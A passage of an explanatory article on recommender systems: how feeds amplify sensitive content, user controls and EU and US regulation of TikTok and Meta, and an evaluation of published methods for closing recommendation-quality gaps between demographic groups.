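The researchers generated 100 recommendations for each of 1,000 random users. On both datasets, matrix factorisation amplified warnings least, and on average it recommended fewer items with warnings than people had in their histories. A list of the highest-rated films amplified warnings most in the first dataset, and random selection did in the second. So personalisation doesn't automatically push people towards sensitive material, at least when a model trains once on ratings or likes.

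This test differs from Ella's problem in several ways. A rating or a like is a deliberate judgement, while a short-video feed learns mostly from what people watch. The test also had no feedback loop, and an average over random users is weak evidence about vulnerable ones. Nobody had voted on 79% of the possible pairs of a film and a warning, and the measure treats those as having no warning, so a recommender that favours obscure films can look safer than it is.

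Like calibration, the measure compares the feed with the user's history. If a feed has already filled 60% of Ella's history with dieting videos and keeps showing her 60%, the amplification is zero.

### Controls in the user's own words

One remedy is to let people correct the system. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests and give feedback on recommendations in their own words. According to Trattner, a language model interprets what people write, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Someone could ask for fewer disaster videos but keep the local newspaper, which would be hard to do with a menu.

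Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and the two may conflict. Suppose Ella writes that she wants no more dieting videos, but the feed still shows her one and she watches it to the end. If the system treats her request as one signal among many, watching enough of these videos could outweigh it. Trattner argues that an explicit removal should stay in force until the user changes it, and suggests testing whether excluded topics come back.

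There is little evidence on how effective written controls are. In the test of Meta's earlier CLEAR system, a dedicated fetching step brought newly added interests into people's feeds sooner. Adding an interest in jazz is easier than removing one in dieting, though, because the system only has to find some jazz but must recognise nearly every dieting video.

Evidence on older controls is mixed. In Jamie and colleagues' test, avoiding mental health videos cut them from about 45% of the feed to 11–13%. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites research finding that the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, so the reduced share could still mean ten or more mental health videos a day. Kailey Stephen-Lane, another user the *Post* interviewed, said that pressing "not interested" no longer seemed to work against videos that worsened her obsessive-compulsive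 disorder. TikTok's "Manage Topics" menu lets users adjust 12 subjects, but mental health was not among them at the time of the *Post*'s analysis.

It is also hard to tell who uses these controls. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok's risk report evaluates such tools by how many people adopt them rather than by what they change. People in distress may be the least likely to open a settings menu, and someone with an eating disorder might use a written control to ask for more dieting videos. A feed that followed such requests more closely would not protect them. Parents can't be relied on to protect them either, since the European Commission has observed that parental controls take time and skill to set up.

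### European and American law on feeds

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and to take effective measures against them. Article 38 requires them to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Separate voluntary guidelines on protecting minors, issued in July 2025, recommend complete and permanent feed resets.

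On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

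TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 report to regulators that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video obeys the rules. The report describes a system that spaces such videos out, but Isola found that it doesn't state how much repetition TikTok allows. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it removed. But the spacing system deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether Ella gets a fifth dieting video in a row. A better test would measure how often, and for how long, people get such sequences with and without the safeguard.

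The Commission had reached a separate preliminary finding on addictive design in February 2026 and said that TikTok should adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called that finding "categorically false". TikTok also disputes the November finding. It can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026), who has researched TikTok for Amnesty International, wants binding design rules rather than quick fixes.

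In the US, the dispute has largely been about what companies knew and how they designed their products. When Reuters described Meta's internal study in 2025, the company faced state and federal investigations into Instagram's effects on children, and lawsuits from school districts. The districts alleged harmful product design and deceptive marketing, and cited earlier leaked research in which Meta staff worried that recommendations might harm young people with poor body image. The newer study could help plaintiffs argue that Meta knew which teenagers were seeing the most of this content. It would be less useful for proving that the feed caused the harm, because Meta's researchers wrote that their data couldn't establish that.

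## Methods for reducing the gap, and how well they work

Engineers can try to reduce a quality gap by changing the training data, the training process, the users' learned profiles, or the finished recommendation lists. Researchers have proposed many methods of each kind but have rarely tested them against one another.

### Rebalancing the training data

If one group supplies most of the data, engineers can leave out some of that group's data. In their 2018 audit, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues randomly removed data until men and women had equal shares, then retrained the model. Men supplied about three quarters of the million MovieLens ratings, so balancing the shares means discarding roughly half of all the data. This can make recommendations worse for women too, because a model predicts what a woman likes partly from the ratings of men with similar tastes.

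Rebalancing doesn't give the model more capacity either. In the earlier example with 100 viewers, cutting the majority from 90 viewers to 10 would stop it from dominating the average, but a one-factor model could still fit only one of the two groups.

### Adding a fairness penalty to training

Average-loss training minimises only the mean error. A fairness penalty adds a term that grows when the model treats groups differently. Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues designed penalties for independence, the simplest of which compares the two groups' average predicted ratings:

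mean error + *λ* · (average prediction for men − average prediction for women)²

The number *λ* sets how much accuracy the engineers will give up for independence.

Suppose men rate films 3.5 stars on average and women 3.7, and 72% of the users are men. A very large *λ* forces the average prediction to be the same for both groups. The shared average that adds the least error is about 3.56, so predictions are on average 0.06 stars too high for men and 0.14 too low for women. The penalty makes predicted ratings independent of gender, but it adds more error for the smaller group. Engineers who want to reduce the quality gap can instead penalise the difference in error between the groups.

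### Removing gender from the profile

A model can learn a user's gender from viewing data alone, so some methods try to erase it from the learned profile. One way is to train two models against each other. A guesser tries to predict each user's gender from the profile, while a filter alters the profile to minimise

recommendation error − *λ* · guesser's error

The filter succeeds when the guesser does no better than chance and the recommendations are still good.

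Projection is quicker. Engineers train a simple classifier to guess gender from the profile **h**, which gives a direction **w** (of length 1) along which men and women differ most clearly. They then subtract the part of the profile that lies along it:

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**) **w**

They can repeat this with new classifiers until none of them can guess the attribute.

Earlier, Joe's profile had the numbers (1.0, −0.5) for action and romance. If **w** is (0.8, −0.6), then **w** · **h** is 1.1 and his new profile is (0.12, 0.16). The new profile no longer shows that he is a man, but it also no longer shows that he prefers action to romance, and the system now rates romance slightly higher for him. A real profile has many more numbers and loses a smaller part of its information. The problem remains, though, because anything in a viewing history that reveals gender is also information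 about taste.

### Reordering finished lists

Engineers can also leave the model alone and change its output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, start with a long list of candidates for each user and choose *K* of them. Let *S*ᵤᵢ be the model's score for user *u* and item *i*, and let *W*ᵤᵢ be 1 if the item goes on the final list and 0 if not. The method looks for the choice that will

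maximise Σ *W*ᵤᵢ · *S*ᵤᵢ

subject to |quality for group A − quality for group B| ≤ *ε*

with exactly *K* items for every user. The number *ε* is the largest gap the engineers will accept. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* calls methods of this kind "global-wise", because one user's list can depend on everyone else's.

Suppose Joe and Ann each represent a user group, and the service must choose two of three films for each of them. The last column shows whether the person wanted the film.

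| Film | Model's score | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Joe's first | 0.9 | Yes |
| Joe's second | 0.8 | Yes |
| Joe's third | 0.5 | No |
| Ann's first | 0.7 | No |
| Ann's second | 0.6 | Yes |
| Ann's third | 0.5 | Yes |

If quality is the share of recommended films that the person wanted, and the gap may not exceed 0.2, these are the main options:

| Lists | Joe's quality | Ann's quality | Gap | Total score |
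|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ann gets her third film instead of her first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Joe gets his third film instead of his second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.7 |

The highest-scoring lists break the limit, so the method picks the next row, which improves Ann's list without making Joe's worse. But if Joe's third film had scored 0.7, the total in the last row would have been 2.9, and the method would have made his list worse, because the objective does not rule out levelling down.

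The example also assumes that the service knows which films people want, when in practice it has only the model's scores. Suppose it measures quality by the average score. Joe's list then averages 0.85 and Ann's 0.65. Ann already has the two films with her highest scores, so the only way to narrow the gap is to give Joe films with lower scores. To help Ann, the service needs information about her that the scores don't contain.

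Li and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of beauty, grocery and health products. They compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else, and reported a smaller gap and better recommendations overall. The overall gain is possible because the badly served group was 95% of the users. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* that the original method assumed access to users' true preferences when reordering. They repeated the test with preferences estimated from the training data, in 96 combinations of dataset, algorithm and grouping. How well the method worked depended heavily on the type of item recommended and on how they defined the groups.

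Unlike the other methods, reordering lets a company change its definition of fairness or of the groups without retraining the model.

### Eight published methods under one test

*Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) covers 15 papers, found by searching leading conferences and journals, that each present a method for making recommendations fairer to users. Only eight of the methods could be made to work, in some cases with code requested by email. The paper tests these eight on MovieLens and on a Last.fm dataset with 268 users, comparing men with women and younger with older people.

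The table shows results for gender on MovieLens from the four methods that produce ranked lists. "Balanced neighbours" draws each user's recommendations from equal numbers of men and women with similar tastes, and "co-clustering" sorts users and films into clusters while allowing for gender. Independence is measured by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, where lower is better.

The paper gives only the average score and the gap. Because 72% of these users are men, women's score should be about the average minus 0.72 times the gap. The last column shows this estimate, which could be off by about 0.001 because of rounding.

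| Method | Recommender | NDCG | Quality gap | Independence | Women's NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Neural matrix factorisation | 0.120 → 0.120 | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.024 → 0.006 | 0.107 → 0.109 |
| Rebalancing | Similar users | 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.115 → 0.114 |
| Rebalancing | Similar items | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.030 → 0.031 | 0.113 → 0.112 |
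| Rebalancing | Bestseller list | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.035 → 0.030 | 0.007 → 0.007 | 0.085 → 0.082 |
| Balanced neighbours | Sparse linear model | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 | 0.068 → 0.064 |
| Co-clustering | Cluster model | 0.044 → 0.021 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.013 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.018 |

Most methods barely changed accuracy, and few substantially reduced unfairness. Of those in the table, only reordering seems to have left women better off, and only by 0.002. Rebalancing narrowed the gap more, but it did so by making men's lists worse (levelling down). With the similar-items recommender, men's estimated score fell from 0.151 to 0.142, while women's hardly changed. The paper's own figures still make rebalancing look like one of the more successful corrections.

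Before any correction, the bestseller list came closest to independence from gender among the reasonably accurate recommenders (0.007), because it scores films the same way for everyone. But it also had one of the largest quality gaps (0.035). Men supplied most of the data that determines which films count as popular, and the list suits them better.

#### Better scores without better lists

Five of the eight methods work on systems that predict ratings, where the researchers measured quality by the size of the prediction error. One of these methods adds a fixed number of stars to every prediction for a group so that the two groups' average predictions match. With a matrix factorisation model on MovieLens, this improved the independence score between men and women from 0.056 to 0.034. But adding the same amount to all of a user's predictions doesn't change the order of her films, so the better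 score would make no difference to the list she gets.

Kamishima's penalties also improved independence. The two versions that compare more than the averages cut the distance from 0.056 to 0.032, but women's error then exceeded men's by 0.046 stars, up from 0.029, as expected from the example with 3.5 and 3.7 stars. For age, however, the same two penalties narrowed the gap in error from 0.039 to 0.031.

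The largest reductions in the gap came from an adversarial filter, which cut the gender difference on Last.fm from 0.151 to 0.038, and from a method that adds invented users to the training data, which cut it from 0.145 to 0.029. Both were applied to models that were much less accurate than the others, and both made those models far more accurate. They probably repaired a bad model, which is useful but is little evidence of how well they would work on a good one. On MovieLens, where the starting model was better, the filter cut the gender gap only from 0.038 to 0.034, and the gap between age groups grew from 0.040 to 0.044.

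#### When the larger group is served worse

In the small Last.fm dataset of 268 people, men were the majority but got worse lists than women from all ten uncorrected models, and the difference was significant for seven. These users may not be typical, since the 2021 audit of 358,868 Last.fm users found the opposite. The results still show that it is risky to assume the smaller group needs help, because rebalancing the bestseller list widened women's lead from 0.085 to 0.102.

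Balanced neighbours reversed the gap, from women being ahead by 0.128 to men being ahead by 0.072. By the same kind of estimate as before, women's score fell from about 0.42 to 0.26, while men's rose from 0.29 to 0.33. The method's inventors designed it to even out which genres men and women get, not how good their recommendations are.

The study tested each method only on the kinds of recommender that the method's inventors had used, so it can't show which method is best. It also had to leave out a larger Last.fm dataset because many of the methods needed too much computing power.

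### What newer methods measure

Later methods are more sophisticated, but some of them no longer check whether anyone gets better recommendations.

*Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) presents a graph augmentation method for recommenders that treat users and items as a network, with a link wherever someone has watched or played something. The method searches for a small set of extra links that would narrow the NDCG gap, and adds them only for the worse-served group. The trained model stays the same but makes its recommendations from the enlarged network. When this narrowed the gap, it did so mainly by improving recommendations for the worse-served group, with little effect on the better-served group.

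The method worked well on one of the three models, LightGCN, and had a limited effect on the other two. In the best LightGCN result, the extra links removed the whole gender gap on the MovieLens data that the researchers used to choose them, but a gap of 0.014 remained on the separate test data. The results also depended heavily on the rules for choosing links. On one model, linking people to items their age group prefers made the age gap more than six times as large.

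#### A generative sequential model

*Alleviating User-Sensitive Bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (Liu, Wu and Zhu, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The system adds random noise to the next item in a user's history, and the model learns to recover the item. During training, a penalty pushes the user's learned interests away from the sensitive attribute. On MovieLens the average NDCG was 0.492, slightly above the best competitor's 0.490, but the paper doesn't report it separately for men and women.

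The paper's fairness score measures how well a classifier can guess a user's gender from the model's output. The score is macro-F1, the average of the classifier's F1 scores for men and for women, and the paper treats lower values as fairer. The new model scored 0.2205, compared with 0.4115 for a similar model without the correction.

That number is open to doubt. A classifier that labelled all 6,040 users as women would label 1,709 of them correctly. Its F1 score would be 0.441 for women and 0 for men, which averages exactly 0.2205. Random guessing would score about 0.47. The classifier therefore seems to have stopped working on the new model's output, and a freshly trained one might still recover gender.

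Liu and colleagues also compared the genres recommended by the corrected and uncorrected models. The corrected model recommended fewer action and adventure films and more romances to men, and more thrillers and horror films to women. This is better evidence that users would notice the change, but it doesn't show that they would welcome it.

#### Projection for a language model

*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) applies projection to a small Llama model with a billion parameters. The method first adds features to the model's internal summary of the prompt so that the classifier can detect more complicated traces of gender. After the projection, small trainable components called adapters are meant to restore information useful for recommending.

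The model had to choose from 100 candidates the film a MovieLens user watched next. Before the correction, it was right 58.0% of the time, and a classifier could tell a randomly chosen woman from a randomly chosen man about 72% of the time. Removing gender cut the classifier's success rate to about 51%, close to chance, but also cut the model's accuracy to 39.7%. When the researchers removed gender, age and occupation together and used the adapters, the model's accuracy recovered to 56.1%.

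Cui and colleagues don't say whose recommendations got worse. The drop from 58.0% to 39.7% could have affected men and women equally, or almost entirely one group. Vassøy and Langseth point out that measures of this kind don't assess the recommendations at all. Hiding gender may even widen a gap, because in the earlier example of Mia, the service gave new female users better first lists when it knew their gender.

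### The need for demographic data

Measuring the gap between men and women requires knowing users' gender. Most corrections need the same information, but not always about everyone. Projection needs it only for the people whose data trains the classifier, and engineers can then apply the result to all users. Reordering by gender needs it for every user whose list might change. Li and colleagues avoid the need for gender data by grouping people by activity, and distributionally robust optimisation needs no groups, but neither method can be used to check whether women or older people still get worse lists.

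Collecting the data puts users' privacy at risk even if names are removed, because people have identified users in supposedly anonymous datasets. Vassøy and Langseth think these concerns have made companies more reluctant to publish data, particularly data with sensitive attributes. A company that erases gender from its profiles to protect privacy also can't check whether doing so harmed anyone, unless it keeps the information somewhere else.

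Some researchers guess the attribute instead. One team inferred the gender of users of the review site Yelp from their first names, much as Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Wrong guesses make a gap look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and a share *e* of each has the wrong label, then

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) · true gap

If one in five group labels is wrong, a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.06. A reordering method that allows a gap of up to 0.06 would then leave the recommendation lists unchanged.

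The available methods also tend to use coarse groups. Many can handle only two, so *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* had to merge MovieLens's seven age ranges into two. A correction could close the gap between those two groups and still serve the oldest users poorly.

### Old datasets and unstated harms

Vassøy and Langseth counted 27 studies that used MovieLens data to test fairness to users. Eight used data from Last.fm, and no other dataset was used in more than four. They warn that many of these datasets are getting old and may no longer reflect how people behave. Data on more serious decisions is scarce. One dataset on university subjects is no longer distributed, and one on jobs was never public.

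Deldjoo and colleagues found that many papers also fail to state what harm they are trying to prevent. One example is Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper, in which they try to hide users' gender in the MovieLens data but the average rating each user gives in the Amazon data. They consider it unfair that people who rate strictly are less likely to see poorly rated products, though many strict reviewers would probably prefer that.

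Deldjoo and colleagues also question whether it is unfair for active users to get better recommendations. If a system already gives each person the best recommendations their data allows, then making them worse for people who share a lot of data could itself be unfair. This seems right only if the people who share less do so by choice, rather than because the service has served them badly.

A correction that improves fairness by its chosen measure may still not please users. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a study in which a correction made job recommendations fairer without reducing accuracy, but people who were asked to compare the two versions preferred the original. Their preference does not prove that the correction was wrong, since people can prefer recommendations that limit their opportunities. But the researchers would not have learned of this conflict from logged data.

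### Tests on live services

Vassøy and Langseth's 2023 survey found no live-service tests of methods for improving fairness to users. Deldjoo and colleagues, who also covered fairness to the people and items recommended, found field tests in only three of 83 technical papers. In one, LinkedIn gave a randomly chosen half of its recruiters reordered lists of candidates with a more representative share of women. This large-scale change was meant to benefit the candidates, not the recruiters who received the lists.

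Meta's Variance Reduction System comes closest to a live correction for the people who receive recommendations, but it was designed to achieve a form of independence and did not measure how useful the housing advertisements were to anyone. SPREE and the fairness instructions for language models were also not designed to equalise accuracy, and researchers tested them on existing datasets.

A company could run the missing test of whether a correction helps the worse-served group or merely makes recommendations worse for the better-served one. It would give the correction to a random half of its users, then compare each group's satisfaction and retention with and without it. This would need little new infrastructure. Some users would have to volunteer their gender or age, but a sample would be enough.
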